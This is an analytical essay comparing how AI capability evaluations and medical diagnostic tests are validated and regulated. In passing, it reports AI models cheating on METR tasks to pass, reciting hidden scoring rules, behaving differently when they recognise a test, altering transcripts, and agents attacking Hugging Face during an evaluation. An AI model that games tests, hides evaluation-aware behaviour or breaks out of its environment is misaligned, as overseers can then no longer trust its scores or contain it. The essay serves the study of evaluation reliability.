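Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of which Epoch keeps unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers. In June 2026 Epoch released a revised version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest section shrank from 50 problems to 43.

The 42 percent is the share of problems with flaws, not the share of marks that were wrong. An unclear question may mislead only some models, and a wrong answer key penalizes only models that find the right answer. Wrong keys therefore matter more as models improve. In the hardest section, each problem is now worth 2.3 percentage points.

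Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because few people can solve such problems and fewer still are allowed to see them.

FrontierMath was also less independent of developers than it first appeared. OpenAI paid for its development and received most of the problems with their solutions, although Epoch held some back. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a striking score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

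Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But even without training on a test, a company that has seen it can learn which kinds of problem to prepare for. OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access. The problems that Epoch held back offer a partial check, because it would be suspicious if a model did much better on the ones OpenAI had seen. But with so few problems, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

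### Three time horizons for one model

Even an outside evaluator with no stake in the result has to make choices that can change it. In its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

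Sol sometimes cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest.

Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures reflects their lack of value to a user who wants honest work, but may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks properly. Leaving them out treats them as typical, which inflates the estimate if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because its failures are removed. Counting them as successes measures how well the model satisfies the scorer. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, the lowest estimate is the least cautious, because it treats a capable model that cheats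 as a weak one.

The estimate is so sensitive because the success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If a change in scoring raises the success rate by 20 points at every length, the 50 percent mark moves by two doublings, which makes the time horizon four times as long. The increase from 11.3 to 71 hours is less than three doublings.

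METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures exceed that limit. A medical laboratory would call such results outside its reportable range and report them as above its upper limit. Publishing all three figures is more useful than publishing any one of them, since a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would get a very different idea of the model from one who saw only "270 hours".

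### The government institutes' joint tests

The joint exercises run by the international network of government AI institutes come closest to proficiency testing. In the first, held in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results, and so could the techniques used to make a model run more efficiently. Because of those techniques, two teams that believe they are testing the same model may be testing slightly different versions of it.

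In 2025 the network extended the work to ten languages and then to AI agents, including the fraud tasks that Kenyan researchers helped write. For the language tests, teams translated the prompts and had people grade the answers alongside an AI judge. Because the language, translation and human graders all varied between teams, a model could look less safe in Kiswahili than in English for several reasons. It might really have been less safe, the translators might have made the prompt easier to misuse, or the graders might have been stricter.

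Medical proficiency testing avoids much of this confusion because every laboratory gets the same sample. The institutes can test the same model, but nobody knows its true capability in advance. The exercises were also meant to improve methods, not to identify unreliable teams. They are good evidence that results depend on details a short report might leave out, but they do not provide an error rate for any institute.

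### Does the record favour either kind?

Outside checks have not shown either kind of evaluation to be clearly more accurate. The faults they found, 82 flawed coding problems and a survey with badly chosen answer options, can't be meaningfully compared, and the checks were not equally thorough. OpenAI examined its 138 coding problems individually, while METR mostly read Anthropic's account of its evaluations and asked questions. A developer that never invites a reviewer has no published faults of this kind, whatever the quality of its work. The public record on medical tests is similarly uneven.

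Shared benchmarks are easier to correct than in-house evaluations. Once OpenAI had published its audit of SWE-bench Verified, everyone who used the benchmark could take the flaws into account, whereas correcting Anthropic's survey took two reviews by an organization that needed the company's permission. But a flawed shared benchmark misleads the whole industry until someone notices, even if it has an outside body's name on it, and that can take a long time when the test problems are secret.

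The most useful missing evidence would be a comparison of an in-house test and an outside test of the same capability in the same model, with neither team seeing the other's result first. It would also help to know how many outside reviews developers have declined or stopped, and how much older models' scores change on corrected benchmarks. Developers could publish their graders' error rates for different companies' models sooner than any of this. OpenAI's staff had already read many of the disputed answers by hand in 2025, but they published examples of the grader's mistakes without saying how many they found.

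## Where does the comparison between medical tests and AI evaluations fail?

Medical tests and AI evaluations differ in who has a stake in the result, what happens to a test once its contents are public, whether the thing being tested can react to the test, and how wrong results are discovered later. Medicine has a milder version of each problem, so these differences weaken the comparison but don't make it useless.

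### The developer's stake in the result

A clinical laboratory usually tests a stranger's specimen at a doctor's request, and earns the same fee whether the result is positive or negative. An AI developer tests its own product, and a bad result may oblige it to delay a release, restrict access or spend months on safeguards while competitors sell their models.

An AI developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark, which helps to sell the model, but a low score on a test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A developer's report that its model has a dangerous capability therefore deserves somewhat more trust than a report that it lacks one, although a company may also gain publicity from alarming claims about its product.

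An AI developer that designs its own evaluation has an interest in both the evaluation's reputation and its result, while a laboratory's interest is mainly in its test's reputation. A company that sells a proprietary cancer test earns more if doctors believe the test is accurate, so it has a reason to validate the test on easy samples or choose a flattering cutoff. But once the test is in use, the staff who run it have little reason to prefer one answer for a particular patient.

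Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked in other industries. Hiring an auditor only partly solves the problem, because the auditor may want to be hired again. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors' pay depend less on the companies they audit.

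Evaluators can depend on a developer for more than money. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls while the funding lasts, but they count free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, an evaluator that refuses payment but relies on a developer's credits is not fully independent.

### Is a drug trial a closer comparison?

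A drug maker resembles an AI developer more than a laboratory does in that it tests its own product and a bad result can keep that product off the market. American law lets drug makers run or pay for their own trials but restricts how they do so. A company must send its plan to the FDA before it gives an unapproved drug to patients, and it must register most trials beyond the earliest phase in a public database. The doctors treating the patients often do not know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. The company then gives detailed data to the FDA, whose staff can reanalyse the data before deciding whether the drug may go on sale.

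If AI evaluations followed this model, it would matter less who built the test and more how the developer conducted the study. A developer could still run its evaluations in-house, but it would have to fix in advance the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous, then hand over every run to an outside body that would make the decision. Under such a plan, Anthropic could not have followed up only on the survey answers that implied higher risk.

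Committing in advance matters because a company that tests often enough will eventually get a good result by luck. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites research on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where companies had privately tested up to 27 variants of a model and published only the best. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. A developer that wanted a reassuring result on a dangerous capability could instead report the lowest of the 27 scores, which would on average be as far below the true level.

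The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses, because an approved drug keeps the same formula for years, while a developer may change a model or the software around it within weeks. Drug trials also measure effects in actual patients, whereas many AI evaluations use artificial tasks in place of the situation that matters. Drug trials are the better guide to managing the developer's conflict of interest, but kits and LDTs are more useful for judging the evaluation itself, including its error rates and whether anyone else can run it.

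### Tests that wear out

A test kit rarely becomes less accurate because thousands of laboratories use it. In one exception, Swedish researchers discovered in 2006 a strain of chlamydia that lacked the piece of DNA that two common commercial tests looked for. Infected people tested negative and went untreated, which helped the strain spread in areas that relied on those tests. Published AI evaluations ordinarily risk losing accuracy through use, because their questions can end up in the data developers use to train their next models.

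*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this in four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A model that had never seen the benchmark would probably make up more questions in the same style. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the benchmark's own questions with their answers. After one programming problem, it produced the next four in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

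The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the official answer. For ERNIE, 96.3 percent of HumanEval's programming problems and 80.1 percent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems counted as leaked, compared with 9.1 and 0.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

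| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The lower average may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. On HumanEval, its score falls from 100 to 3.66 percent because nearly every problem had leaked. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may benefit from having seen a question that it cannot recite. The result does show that ERNIE's lead depended on questions it could reproduce from memory.

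The evidence from older models is less worrying. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested 47 public models on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorized the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng concluded that contamination had helped most of the models about equally, raising their scores without changing their order. In a simulation, the order changed appreciably only when contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 percentage points.

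These two findings are compatible. Xiao and Cheng's models date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and ERNIE lost about 15 points more than DeepSeek or Hy3 did. The studies measured contamination differently, so the figures of 15 and 16 are only roughly comparable, but contamination this uneven could change a ranking.

A stable ranking is also little help with a safety decision, which usually depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold. If contamination adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same but the decision may be wrong. The extra points would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking skill, and safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

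### What secrecy can and cannot protect

Evaluators can keep tasks out of training data by making them secret, but then outsiders cannot check the tasks. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, withholds its live questions and publishes its methods, its results and some examples. Another team could build a similar test but could not rerun the original to verify a score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that private benchmarks leave the curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring. Developers are also not tested on equal terms if one of them has seen the secret tasks, as OpenAI had with most of FrontierMath.

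Secrecy also blocks only one of the routes by which answers reach a model, according to Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*. Suppose researchers write a secret test that asks which gene causes a certain disease. The questions themselves never leak, but the answers can still reach the model in four ways:

- It may have trained on the published case reports from which the researchers wrote the questions.
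- It may have trained after scientists announced the discovery, so that a question meant to test prediction tests memory.
- It may have seen so many questions of the same pattern that it can answer without the intended reasoning.
- It may find the answer during the test, on the web or in a file that somebody left in the test environment.

Few published evaluations allow readers to rule all of this out. Two outside coders applied the scheme to 41 documents and found none that addressed every route. But the coders often disagreed, with a median agreement (kappa) of only 0.21 in the main sample of 29 documents. The categories are therefore useful for thinking about a score but not yet reliable enough to grade one.

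Cruz and Aji propose keeping the tasks secret temporarily. Organizers would seal the tasks until every developer had submitted a fixed version of its model, and publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. After running all the models in the same harness, they would release the tasks and the scoring code for anyone to check. Medical proficiency testing similarly uses new samples in each round. This approach is expensive because a set of tasks can serve as a secret exam only once. Scores from different rounds are also comparable only if the new tasks are equally hard.

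### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it picks up signs that it is being evaluated, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar task, whereas a blood sample does not change because someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80 percent of tests. Evaluators will see it misbehave in only 2 percent of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate of 10 percent.

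Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model has concluded, without saying so, that it is being tested. They can more easily detect that it has learned a particular test. In an experiment that repeated earlier work by Schaeffer and Räuker, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 63 computing tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark. On nine of them (14.3 percent), the model stated what appeared to be a hidden scoring rule that was in neither its instructions nor its tools' output. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task. Another task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden scoring program checked.

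An automated judge produced these counts, so some may be wrong. A model can also recall a scoring rule without realizing that it is being tested, or without behaving better as a result. But knowing how evaluators score a task could help a model recognize the task as a test.

Medicine has some experience with reactions to testing. Some patients' blood pressure rises at the clinic, so doctors ask them to measure it at home. Laboratory staff can recognize proficiency samples and might take extra care with them, so CLIA requires laboratories to treat these samples like patients' samples. AI developers can similarly make their tests more realistic or study how a model behaves in ordinary use, but studying ordinary use reveals a dangerous behaviour only after it has begun. More capable models may also become better at recognizing tests, whereas a clinic's effect on blood pressure probably stays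 much the same from year to year.

An AI agent may also be able to interfere with the evidence. Angulo and colleagues cite altered transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a reason not to rely on an agent's own record to show that it stayed inside the test environment.

### Events that should never happen

A biopsy can often confirm a positive cancer test, and a cancer that a test missed will often become apparent later. Researchers can therefore count a test's correct and incorrect results. Many AI evaluations concern events that have never happened and that everyone hopes never will, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. Researchers have no outcomes to check these evaluations against.

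A model can pass every trial in an evaluation and still fail many times in use. If it passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.) At that rate, a model that handled 10 million such requests would fail about 30,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what users will ask.

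Precautions make it harder to check whether an AI evaluation was right. If a developer restricts a model because an evaluation found it dangerous, and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the restriction prevented an attack or the evaluation was wrong.

Medical researchers often lack a perfect reference too. Doctors rarely perform a biopsy on someone who looks healthy and has tested negative, so some missed cancers are never counted. Many psychiatric diagnoses have no biopsy or scan to confirm them. Some AI evaluations have a better reference than most medical tests, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a formal proof is valid. The lack of a good reference is most serious for evaluations of rare and catastrophic behaviour, which also matter most for safety.

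When there are no known cases, researchers can sometimes create them, as the organizers of SPOT/Dx did by editing mutations into human cells. Xiao and Cheng tested their method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The method flagged six of the eight models trained on the original test questions under the standard conditions, and neither of the two trained only on legitimate material. Two controls are too few to establish a false alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both one time in four.

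The method also missed all eight models trained on paraphrased test questions. Xiao and Cheng could detect this contamination only after adding a comparison with newly written questions. An evaluator who builds artificial cases of sabotage or deception would face the same limitation, because those cases show only how well a test detects failures that somebody thought to create.

### Is an AI evaluation a service or a product?

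Judge Jordan distinguished professional services from physical products. If that distinction applied to AI evaluations, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index would look like a service, because the company runs it internally and doesn't sell it as a test. ARC Prize's official scores and AISI's cyber ranges would also look like services, because both organizations keep the tasks and run the tests themselves. A public benchmark that anyone can download would be closest to a product, but even that might not qualify, because a file is not a physical object. The distinction would therefore group most of the evaluations that resemble test kits with developers' in-house evaluations.

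An in-house evaluation could also come to resemble a regulated product without any change in its accuracy. According to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Court Blocks FDA's Final Rule on LDTs* (2025), the court's opinion makes clear that a laboratory's test becomes a regulated device if the laboratory distributes it to another site. By analogy, Anthropic's index would become more like a product if the company gave the software to OpenAI. Its error rates would stay the same, and each company would still be judging its own work.

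Jordan made his distinction to decide what one statute means by "device". Papagiannopoulos suggests that Jordan's reasoning could influence future disputes over diagnostic software and AI tools in clinics, but those disputes would concern the FDA's authority over healthcare, not who should validate a test of an AI model's ability to hack or deceive.

Even in medicine, outsiders can review a service, as New York State does with LDTs. Papagiannopoulos expects closing the federal gap on clinical validity will probably take a new law. A legislature could likewise require outsiders to validate AI evaluations without first deciding whether an evaluation is a service or a product.

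## What lies between self-validation and review before use?

A laboratory's own test can get some outside scrutiny without going through the FDA. New York's health department reviews many such tests, the European Union lets hospitals make their own tests under published conditions, and a Medicare contractor examines the evidence before it pays. A bill in Congress would require laboratories throughout the United States to document that their tests work and let them ask an outsider to confirm it. The four arrangements differ mainly in whether anyone outside the laboratory reads the evidence before the first patient gets a result, and in what happens if the evidence is poor.

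### New York's three tiers

Any laboratory that tests samples from New York needs a permit from the state, even if the laboratory is in California. To offer a test that the FDA has not cleared or approved, the laboratory must also apply to the state's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program. It submits its procedure, its validation data and a form on which it assesses the test's risk.

A test's risk tier determines how long the laboratory has to wait before using it. The laboratory can start using a low-risk test once the state has accepted the form, without a full technical review. A moderate-risk test gets conditional approval, so the laboratory can use it while reviewers examine the data. The laboratory can't use a high-risk test until the review is finished.

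The plasma test that the hospital adapted from a lung-tumour kit would probably be in the high-risk tier, because doctors would use the result to choose a cancer drug. If the reviewers thought the hospital had measured the test's detection limit on too few samples, they would send questions, and the hospital would have to do more work before testing New Yorkers. Meanwhile, a hospital in New Jersey could offer the same test to New Jersey patients.

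In its 2024 rule, the FDA cited New York's experience that most applications could not be approved as first submitted, because of design flaws, inadequate validation data or problems with the process. This is some of the best evidence that outside reviewers find faults that laboratories miss. But like the FDA's figures on early COVID-19 tests, it measures faults in applications, not wrong results for patients.

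### Europe's exemption for hospitals

Under the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics (2017/746), most kits need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government designates to assess devices. Article 5(5) exempts tests that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation, though not from its general requirements on safety and performance. The main conditions are:

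- The institution does not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- Its laboratory has a suitable quality management system and complies with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the test and states that it meets the general requirements, with reasons for any that it does not fully meet.
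- It reviews its experience with the test and corrects problems.
- It explains in its files why no equivalent test on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

All but the last of these conditions already apply. The last takes effect on 31 December 2030, after lawmakers postponed it from May 2028.

Nobody outside the hospital has to read its evidence before testing starts, but the national authority can ask for the justification, inspect the hospital and restrict particular types of in-house test. The authority can at least learn from the public declaration which tests exist, which the FDA has never known about LDTs.

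The last condition would reverse an incentive that American kit makers complain about. A European hospital that wanted to run its own plasma test would have to explain why a company's test was not good enough for its patients. The regulation mentions needs and performance as grounds, but not price. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this condition and allowing some transfers of in-house tests between institutions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. Without the condition, the exemption would be closer to American practice, although hospitals would still have to publish their declarations.

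### When the payer reads the evidence

Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims, runs a programme called MolDX, which other Medicare contractors also use. It covers molecular tests, such as those that detect mutations, in laboratories across 28 states. The laboratory registers its test, receives an identifying code and submits a dossier for a "technical assessment". Reviewers look for analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility (using the result improves patients' care).

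Clinical utility is the hardest of these to show. The hospital might prove that its plasma test finds the mutation accurately and that patients with the mutation respond to a certain drug. A reviewer could still ask whether doctors who had the plasma result chose better treatments than doctors without it.

If the dossier fails, the test remains legal, but Medicare won't pay for it. Most people with lung cancer are over 65, so for this test a refusal could matter almost as much as a ban. It would matter much less for a prenatal test, which Medicare rarely covers. A payer also saves money by refusing, so it may be biased against the test, which makes it a useful check on a laboratory biased in the test's favour.

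### The Enhancing CLIA Act

Neal Dunn, a Florida congressman and physician, introduced the Enhancing CLIA Act (H.R. 8890) on 19 May 2026. The bill would state in law that LDTs are not devices and leave them under CLIA, whereas the VALID Act would have put the FDA in charge of both kits and LDTs. Dunn's bill would also add duties that CLIA lacks (U.S. House of Representatives, *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, 2026).

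The bill defines LDTs more broadly than Judge Jordan did. A company could develop a test in one high-complexity laboratory and perform it in any other it owns. The test could use outside software or another firm's intellectual property, as long as the laboratory that developed it remained responsible. If the company sold the protocol to laboratories it did not own, the protocol would not count as an LDT.

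Starting two years after enactment, the bill would bar laboratories from running an LDT for patients without "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". To show analytical validity, a laboratory would establish performance specifications, much as CLIA already requires. To show clinical validity, it would need documented evidence that the test achieves its stated purpose. The bill lists ten kinds of evidence, from validation studies to "case studies or histories". One kind may be enough, and the health secretary could add others.

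On paper, this would close the largest gap in CLIA, because a laboratory could no longer ignore clinical validity. But the bill sets no minimum accuracy or number of patients, and the laboratory would decide whether its own evidence was good enough. For the plasma test, the hospital might rely on published studies of similar tests without checking whether its own test's results predicted which patients responded to treatment.

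### An optional second opinion

A laboratory could ask an approved third party for a "supplemental affirmation" that its test meets the standard. The health secretary would approve third parties whose procedures were "sufficiently risk-based, rigorous, and not overly burdensome". The FDA would qualify automatically, but it could not apply its device standards or charge more than its fee for a 510(k) application. Approval by New York or a favourable MolDX assessment would also count as an affirmation.

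The reviewer would have 60 days to decide. If it found a problem the laboratory could fix, the laboratory would have 60 days to respond and the reviewer another 30 to decide again, for a total of 150 days.

If the reviewer still found deceptive claims, probable serious harm to patients or a lack of credible evidence for the test, it would have to tell the government within 10 days, unless the laboratory stopped offering the test. After a less serious failure, the reviewer would not have to tell the government, and the laboratory could apply again "without prejudice" to the same reviewer or a different one. It would still be illegal to run a test that fell short of the standard, but the government might never learn that a reviewer had rejected it. The bill would create a public database that names the reviewer that affirmed a test but does not list earlier refusals. A laboratory could therefore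 try several reviewers and publish only the favourable answer.

Affirmation would be optional, but laboratories would have good reasons to seek it. A drug company could rely on an affirmed LDT as the companion diagnostic for a new drug, and Medicare would treat affirmation as equivalent to FDA clearance or approval in its national coverage decisions. Laboratories might therefore submit their most commercially important tests for review, while a hospital's small-volume tests might go unreviewed.

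### The database, error reports and review for cause

Laboratories would have to enter every LDT in the database with its purpose, the type of sample and a summary of its performance specifications. They would normally have to enter a new test within 30 days of its first clinical use, and would have at least three years from the bill's enactment to enter older ones. For a new test without an affirmation, the laboratory would also enter a brief summary of the evidence for clinical validity. Older tests would not need that summary, so the database would contain the least information about the evidence behind tests already in use.

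An oncologist could look up her hospital's plasma test and see its claimed detection limit. But the bill does not require the database to include proficiency results, so she might not learn how well the laboratory does in outside checks. Under the bill, the website "may include access" to the entries, so the public might not be able to see all of them.

Laboratories would also report wrong results that they had not caught in time. They would have five days to report a death or an imminent threat to public health, and would report other serious harm quarterly. Such reports would help if a laboratory learned of its errors, but it may not. A patient whose cancer test missed a mutation may get a less effective drug without anyone connecting the outcome with the test.

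The government could question a test only if it had "specific scientific concerns, based on credible and verifiable information". The laboratory would have 45 days to answer and the government 45 days to consider the answer. If the problem seemed fixable, the laboratory would have another 60 days and the government another 30. A laboratory that still fell short after these periods, up to 180 days in total, would have to stop running the test. To start again, it would need an affirmation from an outside reviewer, which would otherwise be voluntary.

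If a test had an affirmation, the government could use this procedure only when the laboratory promoted the test for a purpose that the affirmation did not support. New evidence that the test was inaccurate for its affirmed purpose would not be enough, and affirmations normally do not expire. The limit would therefore give the most protection to tests that a reviewer had approved by mistake. CMS might still act under its other CLIA powers, since the bill makes breaking the new rules a ground for sanctions against a laboratory's certificate.

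### Who wants it?

Laboratories have generally welcomed the bill. ARUP Laboratories (2026), a large reference laboratory, quoted its chief medical officer, Jonathan Genzen, calling the bill an intriguing step forward. The American Society for Clinical Pathology, in *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), described its aims as regulatory certainty, better accountability and continued innovation. The College of American Pathologists, in *New House bill targets LDT regulations*, stressed that laboratories would face new reporting requirements.

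The case against it rests on Shuren and Hughes's 2024 argument, made before the bill existed, that CMS lacks the expertise to ensure that tests work. The bill would forbid the health secretary to delegate reviews for cause to the FDA, which has the most experience judging clinical validity. The FDA could therefore review a test only when a laboratory chose it as a reviewer. CMS could hire or borrow experts, but it would be starting late.

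An organization would also have a conflict of interest if it accredited a laboratory, sold it proficiency tests and then charged it for affirming its LDTs. The bill would give the health secretary two years to issue rules on such conflicts and forbid CLIA accreditors from making affirmation a condition of accreditation.

The bill's prospects are poor. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on diagnostics policy, it had no cosponsors when Dunn introduced it and no Senate companion, and Dunn is retiring at the end of 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8890 (119th) Full Analysis* listed it as still in committee in September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though another member could reintroduce it.

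### What CMS might change by itself

CMS can update its CLIA regulations without a new law, within the powers the 1988 statute gives it. Many of the technical standards date from 1992. On 16 July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a request for information on how to update the regulations. According to *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the agencies asked what makes it hard for laboratories to establish performance specifications for tests the FDA has not reviewed, and how laboratories commonly modify kits.

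They also asked whether newer methods, such as DNA sequencing, have performance characteristics that the rules overlook, and gave clinical validity as one example. The question is notable because CMS's programme has not covered clinical validity. But Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) rightly warns against mistaking the question for a proposal.

Other questions concerned AI that interprets results, and "data-only" facilities, which analyse genetic data or images without handling samples. National Law Review's *CLIA at a Crossroads* (2026) reports that a group of CLIA advisers had already suggested treating an algorithm as part of the test if it helps produce the result. In a September statement, the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) called for AI tools to meet the same validation and monitoring standards as other laboratory testing.

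The comment period closed on 14 September. A request for information changes no rules, and any change that follows might loosen them. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026), a physician's appeal to keep and strengthen CLIA, warned that CMS was expected to propose deregulation. In October, ADLM (2026) objected to a CMS proposal that would let scientists with doctorates direct high-complexity laboratories without board certification. Every laboratory that runs LDTs is a high-complexity laboratory. AMP had told CMS in September that board certification, along with CLIA and accreditation, helps make laboratories' tests safe and effective. If CMS drops this requirement, laboratories could remain as free to judge their own tests, with less assurance that the people judging them are qualified.

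The FDA has proposed to narrow the gap by easing the requirements for some kits, without requiring anyone to review LDTs. It would move many genetic companion diagnostics for cancer drugs from Class III to Class II, so their makers could use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. That would make it cheaper to sell a reviewed kit and might weaken a company's reason to run the test in its own laboratory instead.

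### A thought experiment: testing a model's hacking skill

No law applies these four arrangements to AI evaluations. In an invented example, a developer has built 40 simulated company networks and lets its new model try to break into each. Its safety policy requires strict safeguards for any model that takes control of eight or more networks. The model takes control of six, so the developer plans to release it with lighter safeguards.

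For this evaluation, analytical validity would mean that the scoring program correctly records a takeover and that repeated runs agree. Clinical validity would mean that success on the simulated networks predicts success against real companies. To support a claim of clinical validity, the developer might hire professional security testers to attack both the simulated networks and the real networks of consenting companies, and see whether the same skills worked on both.

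| Arrangement | What the developer would file | Who would judge it | What the public might see | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The procedure and all validation data | Government specialists | The approval and the purpose it covers | Until the review ends |
| EU exemption | A declaration, with further documents on request | The developer, unless an authority intervenes | The declaration | Almost none |
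| MolDX | A dossier of evidence | An insurer's or large customer's experts | The decision to insure or buy | None before release, but no insurance or sale until the decision |
| H.R. 8890 | A database entry within 30 days of first use | The developer, or a reviewer it chooses | The purpose, a summary of error rates and any affirmation | None, unless the developer wants an affirmation first |

Under the New York arrangement, a test of dangerous capabilities would belong in the high-risk tier. A reviewer would probably notice that 40 networks are too few for this decision. Suppose the model's true success rate at taking over such networks is 25 percent, above the developer's limit of 20 percent. If each network is an independent trial, the model will still take over fewer than eight of the 40 about 18 percent of the time, and the developer will wrongly choose the lighter safeguards. With 160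 networks and a limit of 32, that would happen about 6 percent of the time. The reviewer could ask for more networks or a lower limit.

If the reviewer worked to the deadlines in Dunn's bill, a decision would take 60 days, or up to 150 with corrections, which is a long time for an AI developer. But the reviewer would be judging the evaluation, not the model, so the developer could apply months before a new model was ready, using data from older models. Once the evaluation was approved, the developer could run it on each new model in days, as a hospital runs an approved test on each new patient.

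This would work only while the evaluation stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a new harness can change a result, so a developer that improved its harness would have a modified test. If it had to wait for another review, it might keep using an old harness that understated the model's capabilities. One solution would be to let the developer use the new harness immediately if it raised the model's score, and require a review first if it lowered the score.

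The European arrangement would take the developer little time, but the developer would have to explain why no outside evaluation met its needs. AISI's cyber ranges would be the obvious alternative. The developer could fairly reply that it needs to test unfinished models every day during training, while AISI runs its ranges on its own schedule. If AISI was willing to test the finished model, that would be a weaker reason for relying on the in-house test alone when deciding on a release.

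Under an arrangement like MolDX, an insurer might refuse to cover the developer's liability for attacks until its experts had examined the evaluation. They could also ask whether the result had ever changed what safeguards the developer used, which is the equivalent of the clinical utility question. A large customer would be a worse judge than an insurer, because it mostly wants a capable and reliable model, and the people whose networks are attacked with a misused model are usually not its buyers. Even an insurer would care only about losses it might have to pay for.

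Dunn's bill would suit the developer best, because the company could document the evidence itself and release the model immediately. But a review for cause could take 180 days, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. Affirmations that never expire would be a mistake for AI, because a test can lose its value as soon as its tasks leak into training data. The requirement to report serious errors would be more useful. If hackers used the model for an attack that the evaluation had indicated was beyond its abilities, the developer would have to tell the government within five days of learning about the attack.

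### What could the developer publish?

The developer could safely publish the purpose of its evaluation, the number of networks, the time and computing power the model had for each, the threshold for strict safeguards and the error rates. STREAM recommends reporting similar details for evaluations of chemical and biological risks. The developer should keep the networks and the scoring program secret so that later models cannot train on them, and withhold records of successful attacks that use unfixed flaws. Dunn's bill would let laboratories submit such material privately, because its database would protect trade secrets and information that could compromise national security.

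The reviewer would need to see all of it, so the job would require people who know how to break into networks, can keep the methods secret and have no stake in the developer or its competitors. A government institute such as AISI is the most likely place to find them, but if it had also designed a competing evaluation, it might prefer its own methods. An approved private reviewer would be less likely to have that bias, but the developer could look for a lenient one.

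Unlike a blood test, a cyber evaluation can also cause harm while the developer is still validating it. A laboratory can run a bad test on stored samples without hurting anyone, so New York can wait for the validation data before deciding whether patients should get results. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had relied on the evaluation's score. A reviewer who waited for the data could not prevent such an attack, so before the first trial run the developer would have to file its plan for isolating the model.
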